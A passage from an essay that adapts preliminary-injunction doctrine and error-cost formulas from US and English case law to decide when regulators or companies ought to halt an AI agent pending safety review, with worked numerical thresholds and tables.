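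The leading case on the serious questions test is the Ninth Circuit's *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011). In 2007 a wildfire burned about 27,000 acres of a Montana forest. Almost two years later, the US Forest Service declared an emergency so that a contractor could log 1,652 of those acres without waiting for the usual administrative appeals. An environmental group sued, but the trial judge refused an injunction in a brief order that cited *Winter* without analyzing the claims. The loggers finished about half the job before winter weather stopped them.

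The Ninth Circuit reversed. It found serious questions about whether this was an emergency, particularly because the Forest Service had waited so long to declare one. Delay might cost the government $16,000 in revenue, or $70,000 if nobody bid for the timber later. The judges discounted the larger figure because, if delay raised the chance of receiving no bids from zero to 10%, the expected loss would be only $7,000. The logging couldn't be undone, so the hardships tipped sharply towards the plaintiffs. They still had to show likely irreparable harm and a public interest in the injunction, and the court said it would no longer follow its older cases that had skipped those two factors.

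The Fourth Circuit read *Winter* the other way in 2009 and abandoned its flexible test. The Tenth Circuit followed in 2016, when a panel ruled 2-1 in a case about fracking on public land that courts may not relax any of the four requirements. *The Law of Vibes* (Cogdill, 2024) counts five circuits that use a sliding scale (the Second, Sixth, Seventh, Ninth and D.C.) and three that use a gateway test (the First, Third and Eighth). The D.C. Circuit arguably belongs in neither group, since it has repeatedly left the question open.

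### Rulings in 2026

Several courts considered the question again in 2026 but did not settle it. The Ninth Circuit (2026) applied the serious questions test again in May. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a plaintiff suing either company in federal court there would get a more favorable test than one suing in Virginia.

The Fourth Circuit kept the stricter rule in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026). Two unions and a retirees' group wanted to keep staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a federal cost-cutting unit, out of Social Security records. The full court vacated their injunction because they hadn't shown irreparable harm.

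The court's judges also disagreed about using probability to assess a plaintiff's case. An earlier panel had observed that a plaintiff who must win five independent issues, with a 75% chance on each, has poor odds overall (about 24%). Nine of the 15 judges disavowed any suggestion that trial judges should assign such numbers and multiply them. Judge Richardson, writing for six, replied that probability still applies in a courtroom.

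Richardson seems right about the mathematics, and the majority accepted that cases with more issues can be harder to win. In a safety review, the same arithmetic strengthens the case for a halt, because the agent has to pass every test. If it faces five independent tests and has a 90% chance of passing each, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. The overall safety of an agent that looks fairly safe on each test can therefore be as doubtful as the server agent's.

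The most flexible ruling is the Sixth Circuit's *PCC Airfoils, LLC v. Daugherty* (2026). An engineer left for a competitor after 26 years, and his former employer suspected him of printing four confidential documents before leaving. Forensic analysts couldn't confirm that he had. The trial judge refused an injunction because the company hadn't proved each factor by clear and convincing evidence. The Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the factors are not prerequisites and that the "clear showing" in *Winter* refers to the overall balance. It still required some likelihood of success and some irreparable injury.

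This is roughly the last row of the table, and the Supreme Court might not accept it. The Sixth Circuit supported the idea that factors can outweigh each other by citing a passage in *Winter* in which the Navy's interests outweighed the harm to the plaintiffs. That passage supports refusing an injunction despite irreparable harm, but not granting one when the harm is unlikely.

The Supreme Court used something close to a gateway test in August 2026, in a dispute over that year's midterm elections. A party seeking a stay pending appeal must first show likely success and likely irreparable harm, which are "the most critical" factors, and then that the balance of equities doesn't weigh against relief. The Court was describing stays, so the circuits can keep their own tests for preliminary injunctions. But the order gives little reason to expect the Court to endorse a sliding scale, and neither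 does Justice Kavanaugh's record. As an appeals judge in 2009, he read *Winter* as making each factor an independent requirement.

### England's lower bar

English judges require less on the merits. In *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975), the owner of a patent on absorbable surgical stitches sought an injunction to keep a rival's product off the market until trial. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction because the owner had no prima facie case, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, restored it. Lord Diplock held that a plaintiff needs only a "serious question to be tried", meaning a claim that isn't frivolous. Judges shouldn't try to resolve conflicting evidence or difficult law at this stage.

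The English judge then normally refuses the injunction if damages would fully compensate the plaintiff and the defendant could pay them. If damages wouldn't be enough, the judge normally grants the injunction, provided the plaintiff could compensate the defendant if it proves wrongful. If it is unclear whether money would adequately compensate either side, the judge weighs the inconvenience to each and, if it is about equal, preserves the status quo. The judge considers the strength of each side's case last, and only if undisputed evidence shows that one is much stronger.

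The server agent would almost certainly be paused under this approach, but so might an agent with a 15% chance of failing its review. That seems to be a weakness, because a judge shouldn't ignore the difference between a 15% chance and a 40% chance if the evaluators can distinguish them.

Lord Diplock's reasoning about the stitches is more useful. Once doctors and patients were used to the rival product, the patent owner might find that taking it away was commercially impractical, even after winning at trial. People can come to depend on an AI agent just as quickly, which would make the agent harder to stop at the final review.

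Lord Diplock later allowed an exception, in *NWL v. Woods* (1979), for cases where the interim decision will in practice end the dispute. He said the judge in such a case should consider how likely the plaintiff is to win.

*National Commercial Bank Jamaica v. Olint* (2009) gave the merits a more general role in the decision. A bank wanted to close the accounts of a currency-trading firm, and Jamaica's Court of Appeal ordered it to keep them open. The Privy Council in London, Jamaica's highest court of appeal, sided with the bank. Lord Hoffmann wrote that a judge should take the course that seems likely to cause the least irremediable prejudice to either side. The choice depends on how likely and how serious the prejudice is, whether money could repair it, and how likely the order is to prove wrong, based on the merits.

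*Olint* works well for the server agent. The 40% doesn't disqualify the request, and the judge still weighs it as 40% after finding a serious question. The approach is very close to the error-cost formula but doesn't use numbers, so two judges with the same evidence could easily reach different answers.

### Arguments about flexibility

The best reason for a flexible merits test is that judges know so little at the start of a case. Judge Mosman, concurring in *Cottrell*, wrote that a judge can predict harm much better than success. Both sides in that case agreed that more than 1,600 acres would be logged without an injunction, but parties are often mostly guessing about facts important to the merits. He concluded that whether there are serious questions "has a legitimate answer", though whether the plaintiff is likely to win often doesn't.

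This argument is weaker for AI, because harm from an agent can be as hard to predict as the result of its review. A stronger, related argument is that the party asking for a halt usually has the least information about the merits, since the operator holds the logs, the internal test results and the model itself. Under a strict test, an operator would benefit from disclosing as little as possible before the hearing.

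Critics of the sliding scale worry about the discretion it gives judges. Cogdill notes that a plaintiff with a novel claim could win an injunction in California and lose in Virginia, and that the American Bar Association's leading practice tip is to choose the court, and the likely judge, carefully. This is unattractive, but some of it comes from different circuits using different tests. Adopting the sliding scale in every circuit would reduce that problem as much as abolishing the scale would. Individual judges would still have discretion under either test, because even a strict test requires them to decide what counts as "likely".

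Judges' leanings can also affect how they assess the merits. Like Bray, Cogdill expects judges to stick to their first view, and adds that they are overconfident about predicting outcomes and especially reluctant to change their minds if refusing an injunction led to harm. Cogdill does not think this favors a rigid test. The sequential test is the worst of the three, in Cogdill's view, because it makes the judge commit to a prediction about who will win, which leaves more to defend later than finding only a "serious question" would.

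Justice Kennedy's complaint in *Nken* about the lack of figures on stays prompted Marouf, Kagan and Gill (2014) to study 1,646 immigration appeals. Cogdill reports that courts had refused to stay deportation in about half of the appeals that the immigrants went on to win. Cogdill wrongly treats this as an error rate of about 50% for stay decisions, because the figure leaves out the immigrants who lost. The figure suggests that judges often miss strong cases at the interim stage, but it doesn't establish why.

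Another critic, Eric Brooks (2023), would remove most of the balancing. In Cogdill's account, Brooks wants judges to rule mainly on the merits and to consider harm only to the extent that waiting would prevent the court from correcting a mistake. Otherwise, in his view, judges replace the law with their own "freelance efficiency analysis". This is a fair objection to a judge who halts a lawful AI product because it seems too harmful to society. It is much weaker when the merits concern safety, as in a company's internal review, because the reviewers are supposed to weigh harms.

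For an AI regulator, the most serious objection to a sliding scale is that it allows coercion on a weak claim. Some courts accept a "novel question" as a sufficient showing on the merits, and almost any new AI agent presents one. If novelty is enough, the merits factor rules out almost no requests, and the decision depends on the harms. A competitor or a hostile official could then obtain a halt by describing a frightening enough harm, and the operator might accept unreasonable conditions just to resume deployment.

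Defenders of the serious questions test can reply that the plaintiff must also show likely irreparable harm and a sharp difference in hardships. Those requirements would protect an operator whose customers depend heavily on its agent, but they would protect the maker of the server agent much less, since halting that agent causes little hardship. For a system like that, some requests for a pause have to be screened out on the merits.

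Cogdill proposes a compromise in which a serious question and a threat of irreparable harm would create a presumption in favor of an injunction. The defendant could rebut the presumption by showing that the equities or the public interest weigh more heavily against an injunction. This is easier for plaintiffs than the test in *Cottrell* because the hardships would no longer have to tip sharply in their favor. Cogdill criticizes the sliding scale for encouraging weak and expensive claims, but the proposal sets the same low bar on the merits and would presumably encourage them too.

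### A version for AI halts

The serious questions test suits AI halts best, if the people applying it are stricter than some courts about what counts as serious. They should require evidence of a specific fault, such as logs of deleted backups or a test result that someone else can reproduce. It shouldn't be enough that a system is new or that nobody can rule out a disaster. They should then assume the fault exists when they assess the harm, for the reason given earlier.

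The test should also become stricter as a halt does more harm or becomes more permanent. If hospitals rely on an agent to schedule operations, the hardships on each side may be close, and whoever wants the halt should have to show that the agent will probably fail its review. The same should apply if the operator would retire the model before the review ended. *NWL v. Woods* and the Second Circuit's exception both support a closer look at the merits in that situation.

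Only some decision-makers are free to adopt this version. A federal judge in Virginia has to apply the Fourth Circuit's rule, and a regulator has to apply its statute. A legislature could write the serious questions test into an AI law, but after *Starbucks* it would have to do so explicitly if it wanted federal judges to apply the test. A company is free to adopt it and has less reason to fear being coerced by a weak claim, because it can end its own halt at any time. It could reasonably halt an agent on weaker evidence than a court would need, especially when last year's version of the agent is still available.

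## Setting the threshold from the costs of being wrong

Under the serious questions test, a weaker case can succeed if the hardships tip sharply enough, but courts rarely explain how sharply they must tip for a case of a given strength. A 40% chance that an agent is unsafe may justify a halt that causes very little disruption, and a 5% chance may be enough if the agent could do terrible damage. Setting the threshold means comparing the harm from halting a safe agent with the harm from letting an unsafe one run.

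### Leubsdorf's standard

In 1978 the law professor John Leubsdorf proposed a standard based on that comparison. He thought courts used so many versions of the injunction test that the wording probably had little effect on results. He wanted judges to minimize the "probable irreparable loss of rights" that hasty decisions cause. The judge multiplies the defendant's irreparable loss from an injunction by the probability that the defendant will win the case, and the plaintiff's irreparable loss from a refusal by the probability that the plaintiff will win. The judge grants the injunction if the first result is smaller.

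Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, describes the main example before attacking it. A poor man claims an extra $20 a month in welfare, which would be worth $32 to him because he could buy food in bulk. The case will take five months, so the welfare agency has $100 at stake and he has $160. Neither could recover a loss from the other, because he has no money and the agency is immune from claims for past months. The judge gives him a 40% chance of winning.

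Ordering the payments has an expected cost of 60% of $100, or $60. Refusing has an expected cost of 40% of $160, or $64. The judge should therefore order the payments, even though the man will probably lose his case. Leubsdorf saw this as an advantage of doing the arithmetic, since a judge relying on intuition might have refused.

### The surgical staplers

In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), Richard Posner, a Seventh Circuit judge well known for applying economics to law, expressed Leubsdorf's standard as an algebraic formula.

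Hospital Products was a small company that made surgical stapling systems. American Hospital Supply, the world's largest distributor of medical supplies, had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States. Their contract renewed automatically unless the distributor gave notice by June 3, 1985. The distributor confirmed the renewal that day, but the next day the manufacturer announced that it considered the contract terminated, and it soon told the distributor's dealers the same. The distributor sued and won a preliminary injunction that kept the contract in force. Two months later, the manufacturer filed for bankruptcy.

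Each company risked losses that a later judgment might not make good. The distributor held between $10 million and almost $30 million of unsold staplers, and an insolvent manufacturer would probably never pay damages. The injunction tied the manufacturer to a hostile distributor for another year and might help put it out of business. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the injunction proved wrongful, but the money might be paid only after the manufacturer had failed.

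Under Posner's formula, a judge should grant the injunction only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the plaintiff's irreparable harm if the judge refuses, and Hd is the defendant's irreparable harm if the judge grants. Harm to outsiders, such as the hospitals that buy staplers, goes into Hp or Hd depending on which decision would cause it.

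Posner never put numbers into the formula. He called the distributor's threatened loss substantial, left open how much weight the bankruptcy deserved, and thought the distributor was very likely to win. The court upheld the injunction two to one.

### Deriving the threshold

For an AI halt, let p be the probability that the final review would stop the system. Let H be the irreparable harm from a wrongful continuation, and C the irreparable harm from a wrongful halt. Both cover only the period of the review.

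Leaving the system running has an expected cost of p × H, and halting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The error-cost formula therefore favors a halt when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives C − p × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (H + C) > C, and dividing by H + C gives:

p > C / (C + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Three cases show how it changes:

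| Harm of wrongful continuation (H) | Cost of wrongful halt (C) | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% |

The units don't matter, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of H to C. Someone who can't say how bad either mistake is in absolute terms may still be able to judge that one is about nine times as bad as the other.

A low threshold means that most halts will be wrongful. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 agents like the one in the first row, each with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Halting them all produces 80 wrongful halts, at a total cost of 800. Leaving them running produces 20 wrongful continuations, at a total cost of 1,800. Halting is clearly better, but four out of five operators will be able to say that the regulator stopped a safe product.

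Lichtman's *Irreparable Benefits* (2007) describes a choice between making fewer errors and making less severe ones. Halting a deployment only when the system is more likely than not to be unsafe minimizes the number of errors, while weighing the harms accepts more errors to avoid the worst ones. A regulator that chooses a low threshold would be wise to explain this in advance, because otherwise its record of mistaken pauses will look like incompetence.

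The formula also resolves the difficulty with the server agent, because it has no separate requirement that harm be likely. The agent's 40% chance of failing the review is p. H is the harm to expect from an agent that should be stopped, so it includes the 80% chance that a faulty agent destroys records. If L is the loss from the destroyed records, a halt is justified when 0.4 × 0.8 × L exceeds 0.6 × C, or when L is more than about 1.9 times C. C is small for this agent, so it should be halted.

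A federal judge can't rely on the formula alone, because *Winter* requires likely harm. Mullenix reports that as early as 1986, another Seventh Circuit panel held in *Lawson Products v. Avnet* that the formula applies only after the plaintiff has met the usual requirements for an injunction.

### The cost of halting an unsafe system

The error-cost formula multiplies C by 1 − p, so the cost of a halt counts only if the halt proves wrongful. This makes sense in most lawsuits. If the stapler manufacturer had no right to cancel its contract, the injunction only made it do what it was already obliged to do. This is why Leubsdorf wrote about losses of *rights*.

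A safety regulator may disagree. Suppose hospitals use an AI agent to schedule operations, the regulator halts it for six weeks, and the review finds it unacceptable. The halt was correct, but some patients still waited longer for surgery. A regulator who counts that loss whatever the review finds treats C as a certain loss from halting, and should halt only when p × H exceeds C. The threshold for p is then C / H.

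| H | C | Threshold if C counts only when the halt is wrongful | Threshold if C always counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 75 | 25 | 25% | 33% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 90 | 90% | Never halt |

The choice makes little difference in the first row. But when the costs are equal, one regulator halts any system that is more likely than not to be unsafe, while the other gains nothing from halting even a system it knows to be unsafe.

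Part of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in H. Suppose an unsafe agent would do 100 units of damage during the review and provide 10 units of benefit, for a net harm of 90. With a net H of 90, the error-cost formula gives a threshold of 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. With a gross H of 100, the second rule gives 10 / 100, also 10%. The rules conflict only if the regulator puts the same H into both. Anyone setting a threshold therefore has to specify whether H is the damage before or after subtracting the system's benefits. Subtracting the benefits from H and then using C / H would count them twice.

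Posner's comparison with negligence law obscures this choice. He called his formula a counterpart to one by Judge Learned Hand, under which a shipowner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. But the shipowner pays for stronger moorings whether or not the ship would have broken loose, so Hand's formula is the second rule, with the cost of the precaution as C.

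A separate question is whether the benefits of an unsafe system should count at all, and legal scholars disagree about a version of it. Richard Brooks and Warren Schwartz (2005), in *Legal Uncertainty, Economic Efficiency, and the Preliminary Injunction Doctrine*, worry that people whose rights are uncertain enjoy all the benefits of what they do but discount the harm to others by the chance that the law is on their side. An operator that is 70% sure it will win in court might treat $10 million of harm to others as if it were $3 million.

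Brooks and Schwartz want preliminary injunctions to encourage efficient conduct. According to Leubsdorf (2007) in *Preliminary Injunctions*, they would grant an injunction to every plaintiff who has some claim and posts a bond covering the defendant's damages. He replies that courts should keep considering the merits and the irreparable injury to each side's rights. His approach seems better for AI because a bond rule would favor rich companies. A large competitor with weak evidence could afford the bond to halt an agent, but an outside evaluator with strong evidence probably couldn't.

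A reasonable compromise is to separate the operator's losses from everyone else's. The operator has no good claim to revenue from a system that should never have been running, so its losses should count only if the halt is wrongful. Its customers did nothing wrong, so their losses should count whether or not the halt is warranted. Suppose H, the harm from failing to halt a system that should be halted, is 50 before subtracting any benefits, and a halt would cause the operator to lose 40 and its customers 10. If p is the probability that a halt is warranted, halting is justified when 50p exceeds 10 + 40(1 − p), which gives a threshold of 56%. Posner's formula instead puts harm to outsiders in the same term as harm to the defendant, so it counts only if the injunction was a mistake.

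### Irreparable benefits

A wrong decision can also give someone an undeserved gain that nobody can take back. Lichtman argues that judges should count these irreparable benefits along with irreparable harms. In his example, a company holds a patent on a chemical process that reduces mutations in animal cells, and a rival is researching something similar. If the judge wrongly lets the research continue, the patent holder suffers and the rival gets a head start it shouldn't have. If the judge wrongly stops the research, the patent holder gets months of protection it didn't deserve.

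Lichtman would add both gains to Posner's formula, so a judge would grant the injunction when P × (Hp + Bd) exceeds (1 − P) × (Hd + Bp). Bd is the defendant's irreparable benefit from a wrongful refusal, and Bp is the plaintiff's irreparable benefit from a wrongful injunction.

This could substantially change the threshold for halting an AI. Suppose H and C are both 50, so the threshold starts at 50%. If the operator of an unsafe agent would keep users worth 30 that it gained during the review, the threshold falls to 50 / 130, or 38%. If a competitor requested the halt and would keep customers worth 30 after a wrongful halt, the threshold rises to 80 / 130, or 62%.

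Lichtman treats undeserved gains as a cost because they change how people behave. A company that can profit from infringing a patent has less reason to invent an alternative. Likewise, an operator that keeps the users it won with an untested agent has less reason to test the next one.

The extra terms make no difference if one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, because both sides of the inequality double and the result is the same as Posner's. If each party's possible gain equals its own possible loss, the harms and benefits cancel, leaving only the merits and a threshold of 50%. Lichtman thinks neither condition is likely to hold exactly. He also points out that some gains are easier to reverse than the matching losses. A court can make a company hand over the money from unlawful sales, but it can't easily work out how many sales a company has lost. By the same logic, a fine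 could recover an operator's subscription fees, though perhaps not its lead over competitors.

Petty (2007), in *The Relative Weight of Irreparable Benefits*, accepts the basic idea but would give gains less weight than losses. People dislike a loss about twice as much as they like an equal gain. In one experiment, researchers gave coffee mugs to some participants and let the others try to buy them. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Petty also argues that it's easier to tell whether someone has suffered a loss than whether they have benefited. The law already treats some errors as worse than others. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt because convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty.

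The mug experiments are weak evidence here because they show how people value their own possessions, whereas Lichtman is concerned with what companies will do if they can keep what they wrongly gain. Petty's point about measurement is better. If the operator's gain of 30 counts for half, the threshold in the earlier example rises from 38% to 43%. Petty then fairly asks whether it's worth adding factors to the test only to discount them. Another response, *Against Irreparable Benefits* (2007), calls Lichtman's case "valid, but perhaps overstated".

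A regulator usually gains nothing from a wrongful halt, so for AI the extra terms matter mostly when companies are racing each other. Leaving them out in that situation would be a mistake.

### Objections to the formula

Judge Swygert dissented in the stapler case and strongly objected to the formula. He thought that injunction decisions depend partly on the "feel" of a case, and that the formula all but eliminated the trial judge's discretion. Judge Will had the same worry in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance* (1986) and said the traditional test "ain't broke". He called the formula "intellectually diverting" but doubted that it would have improved the decision of the trial judge, who had carefully considered the usual factors.

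Silberman (1987), in *Injunctions by the Numbers*, suspects that the formula was really a way to give appeals courts more control. If harm and probability look measurable, appeals judges may feel entitled to measure them again, even though only the trial judge heard the witnesses.

Posner had anticipated some of this. He wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard", that judges usually can't quantify the factors, and that appeals courts should give trial judges substantial deference. Will's confidence in the traditional test also seems unwarranted, since even Mullenix, who wanted to abandon the formula, accepted that the existing standards were in disarray, and the circuits still disagree 40 years later.

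The concern about discretion is weaker outside court. Precedent and the prospect of appeal constrain a trial judge, but not an executive deciding whether to halt the company's own product, who probably has too much discretion already.

Swygert also asked "why bother" with the formula if it only restates the four-factor test. The formula adds something the test doesn't specify, which is how much of one factor makes up for a lack of another. Swygert needed to know this too, and in effect he applied the error-cost formula with H equal to C. He argued that the harms in the stapler case were at best equal, so the distributor had to show that it would more likely than not win, because only then would the expected harm from wrongly refusing the injunction exceed that from wrongly granting it.

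#### False precision

Mullenix shows that a small change in the estimated chance of success can reverse the result of Leubsdorf's welfare example. The judge should order the payments if the chance is 40% but refuse if it is 38%, because the expected cost is then $60.80 for refusing and $62 for ordering them. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. Mullenix adds that probabilities work for dice and cards because the same events recur, whereas every lawsuit is different.

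But a mistake this close to the threshold adds little to the expected loss, only $1.20 if the judge orders the payments at 38%. Larger errors do matter. If the man's real chance were 20%, ordering the payments would have an expected cost of $80, compared with $32 for refusing. So the judge has to be able to tell 20% from 40%, which is still difficult but much more realistic. Estimating p for an AI system is difficult in other ways, though evaluators can at least run the same agent many times.

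#### Harms without a price

The $32 in the welfare example is also questionable. Mullenix points out that $20 buys $20 of groceries, and the other $12 is only the man's own valuation. Without the $12, each side has $100 at stake and he should lose. If he valued the food at $35, he would win even with a 38% chance of success. Mullenix warns that, in the extreme case, the highest bidder could buy an injunction.

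Mullenix also sees a contradiction in putting a number on irreparable harm. Judges grant injunctions because money can't make up for some losses, and if they can calculate the loss, they can award damages instead. Leubsdorf's example avoids this contradiction because neither side could collect damages, but Mullenix considers that situation too unusual to build a theory on. It is much more common with AI, since an agent could easily do more damage than its operator can pay for, or harm people who never discover the cause.

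The critics also have to compare values, because a judge who finds that the hardships "tip sharply" has already decided that one harm is much worse than the other. The formula requires the judge to state roughly how much worse, but not to put a price on either harm.

The law professor Laurence Tribe, whom Mullenix quotes, raised a better version of the objection when he warned that things that are easy to quantify tend to dwarf things that are hard to measure. In an AI review, the operator can calculate its lost revenue precisely, but nobody can measure patients' loss of trust in their medical records that way. The operator can probably also hire better economists. Judges who weigh harms in words rather than numbers can sometimes resist this pressure, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Cottrell* when it had dollar figures for the government's loss but none for the harm to the forest. Someone using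 the formula could reduce the bias by choosing a rough ratio before seeing the operator's figures, but I doubt anyone could remove it completely.

#### Hidden judgments

Mullenix's most serious charge is that numbers conceal the real basis of a decision. Mullenix regards two early trial court rulings as the usual rough justice made to look scientific. In *MidCon v. Freeport-McMoran* (1986), a pipeline company wanted to block a takeover. The judge cited Posner's formula, treated the harms to the two sides as about equal, called the company's chances of winning "a long shot" and refused the injunction. In *Nagy v. Custom Hoists* (1986), the judge found a "moderate" risk of irreparable harm that roughly balanced the harm to the other side, thought the plaintiffs' chances "rather low", and also refused.

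Neither judge calculated anything, but their reasoning is easy to follow. The harms were about equal, so the plaintiffs needed a better than even chance of success, and they didn't have one. A losing plaintiff would know exactly which judgment to challenge. The judge in *Nagy* saw this clarity as the formula's main virtue, because a judge using it has to assess how substantial each factor is. Silberman, who hoped the formula would soon disappear, conceded that it helps people picture how harm and the likelihood of success relate.

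The *Lawson* panel raised a more practical problem. The formula gives a yes or no answer, but a judge can choose among many orders with different costs. A simple fix is to compare the expected cost of every option. Take an agent with H at 90, C at 10 and a 20% chance of being unsafe. The expected cost is 18 for leaving it running and 8 for halting it. Suppose that cutting off its internet access would prevent 80% of the harm, reducing H to 18, and would cost only 2 if the agent is safe. The expected cost of that restriction is 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 2, or 5.2, so it is better than a full halt.

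### When H is wrong by a factor of ten

For a new AI system, an estimate of H could easily be ten times too high or too low. The effect on the threshold is large:

| C | Best estimate of H | Threshold if H is ten times smaller | Threshold at the best estimate | Threshold if H is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 53% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 50 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 90 | 10 | 99% | 90% | 47% |

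In the first row, a regulator can confidently halt an agent if it has a 60% chance of being unsafe and leave it running if the chance is 0.5%. Between about 1% and 53%, where most of the difficult cases fall, the right decision depends on a number that nobody knows well.

Underestimating H, however, can lead to a much larger loss than overestimating it. Suppose the agent in the first row has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If H is 9, halting the agent raises the expected loss by 6.2 compared with letting it run. If H is 900, letting it run raises the expected loss by 172 compared with halting it. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means using the average of the possible values of H, which depends mostly on the largest value. If 9, 90 and 900 are equally likely, the average is 333 and the threshold falls from 10% to 2.9%.

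This is an argument for caution, but it applies to C as well. If C is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100, its average is 37, and the threshold returns to 10%. A regulator that considers the worst case for the harm but only the typical case for the halt will stop too many systems.

When H is uncertain, people also have a reason to exaggerate it. Anyone who persuades the regulator to multiply H by ten cuts the threshold in the first row from 10% to about 1%, and a large enough exaggeration could cut it almost to zero. Silberman objects that the formula has no minimum probability of success. Posner later accepted one in *Centurion Reinsurance v. Singer* (1987), where he wrote that a plaintiff with "only a very slight chance" should lose however strongly the harms favor an injunction.

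A fixed minimum probability would be risky for AI, because even a 1% chance of catastrophe could justify a halt if the evidence for it is good. Requiring evidence of a specific fault, as with the serious questions test, is a better safeguard. Without such evidence, nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance, and whoever chooses the numbers can get any answer they want from the formula.

It often helps to start from p and calculate how large H must be, relative to C, to justify a halt. H must be more than (1 − p) / p times C. That means more than 1.5 times C at a 40% chance that the system is unsafe, 9 times at 10%, and 99 times at 1%. Reviewers who cannot agree on a value for H may well agree that destroying a hospital's records is more than nine times as bad as six weeks without a scheduling agent.

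All of these calculations treat p as fixed for the whole review, although new evidence may change it within days. Eric Brooks argues that the chance to reconsider, rather than uncertainty, distinguishes a preliminary decision, so judges should also weigh "option value", the value of being able to change course later. Bray similarly separates preserving the court's options from predicting its final ruling, and notes that errors about the merits don't affect these functions equally. A halt whose losses seem too great over a six-week review may be worthwhile for three days if reviewers are likely to learn in that time whether the fault exists.

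## Asking what the review can learn, and how fast

A pause can be worth more or less than the error-cost formula implies, depending on what reviewers learn, how soon they learn it, and whether they can still act on it.

### What an interim order is for

In *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate*, Bray sets existing doctrine aside and asks what a preliminary injunction can usefully do. It has three possible functions:

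- **Preserving options.** The order stops a party from doing something that would leave the court without a useful remedy.
- **Previewing the decision.** The order shows the parties how the judge sees the case, which may prompt them to settle.
- **Accelerating the decision.** The judge is already confident of the result and imposes it now, to spare the parties the wait.

Bray thinks nobody needs an injunction to speed up a decision, because the judge can hold the trial early. A preview of the result helps only if the judge can predict it reliably and the parties can bargain easily. A dispute over an ordinary noncompete clause may qualify, since precedent often determines whether the clause is valid. Predictions are least reliable when the facts need developing and the legal questions are new. It's also unclear whether previews lead to settlements. In one economic model Bray cites, granting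 an injunction makes settlement less likely.

An AI halt fits the first function best. Reviewers of a new agent start with few facts and new questions, so an early prediction of their verdict isn't worth much. If they already know the agent is unsafe, they should finish the review and make a final decision. But they can't retrieve published weights or stolen data when the review ends, which is a reason to halt the agent early. In 2025, Bray urged courts to return preliminary injunctions to this purpose.

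A halt will still work partly as a preview. Customers and investors will read a regulator's halt as a verdict, and the operator may accept conditions that it would otherwise fight. The regulator can weaken that signal by stating clearly what it doesn't know, but probably can't remove it. Bray accepts that courts can't fully separate the functions either.

### Costs and learning

In Bray's account, a judge deciding whether to preserve an option weighs the irreparable harm from inaction against the irreparable harm from action. The judge also considers *learning*, the prospect of improving both estimates through the case itself (documents, expert reports) or through events outside it.

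The merits matter here only because they affect the probability of each harm, except that Bray would also use them as a "negative filter", refusing an injunction to anyone who can't raise a serious question. This approach suits a suspected AI fault because it avoids counting doubt about the fault twice.

Bray also tells judges not to try to prevent all harm before judgment. A "zero tolerance hunt" takes too much effort and risks too many errors, so a judge should settle for an order that is good enough. If reviewers trace most of an agent's danger to its ability to run code on outside servers, they can remove that ability and accept an occasional faulty email. This is poor advice when the remaining risk is catastrophic, because an order is good enough only if people can tolerate the harm it doesn't prevent.

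Courts currently give learning the least attention. They routinely assess an injunction once and then leave it in place until judgment. Bray would have them set time limits more often and ask the parties to suggest milestones for deciding whether to extend or dissolve the order. A judge could even switch an order on and off at set intervals and compare the results.

When a plaintiff challenges a new government rule, Bray prefers an injunction that protects only that plaintiff, so that the court can see how the rule affects everyone else. A regulator could similarly halt an agent for half its customers and watch how it affects the other half. The customers still using the agent would be test subjects, though, and should at least know that they are.

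### A four-week review

Bray says that learning is "not commensurate with" the two costs. In a simple case, however, all three can go into the same calculation.

Suppose a review will take four weeks and has a 5% chance of finding the system unsafe. An unsafe system does $200 million of harm a week, while a safe one provides $5 million of benefits a week. Running the system during the review has an expected cost of 5% × 4 × $200 million, or $40 million. Halting it has an expected cost of 95% × 4 × $5 million, or $19 million. The system should therefore be halted during the review, even though there is a 95% chance that it is safe.

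This assumes that the review will produce an answer. Suppose instead that it has little chance of settling the question, perhaps because the fault appears only after months of use. Four weeks later, the chance that the system is unsafe is still about 5%. What happens next depends on who has to prove what:

- **The operator has to prove safety.** The same calculation favors another four weeks, and then another. Over a year, the halt has an expected cost of $247 million and has become a ban on a system that is 95% likely to be safe. The ban may be right, since running the system for the year has an expected cost of $520 million. But whoever wants a ban should have to justify it as a final decision.
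- **The regulator has to prove danger.** The system returns to service with the same risk as before. The halt has prevented four weeks of possible harm if the system will retire on a fixed date. If it will run for a year whenever it starts, the halt has only postponed the harm.

The speed of the review can also reverse the decision. If the chance that the system is unsafe drops to 2%, running it for four weeks has an expected cost of $16 million, against $19.6 million for halting it, so under the formula it should keep running. But if engineers could run a test that settled the question in three days with the system offline, a three-day halt would cost only $2.1 million, much less than either. The test is a reason to halt only to the extent that halting helps engineers learn the answer, so if they could run it just as quickly with the system online, it wouldn't justify a halt.

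Reviewers can sometimes learn more while the system is running than while it is paused. In the earlier example with the 5% chance, a week of close monitoring might reveal any fault, and the operator could then switch the system off.

| Course of action | Harm if unsafe | Benefits lost if safe | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run for four weeks | $800 million | None | $40 million |
| Halt for four weeks | None | $20 million | $19 million |
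| Run under watch for a week, then decide | $200 million | None | $10 million |
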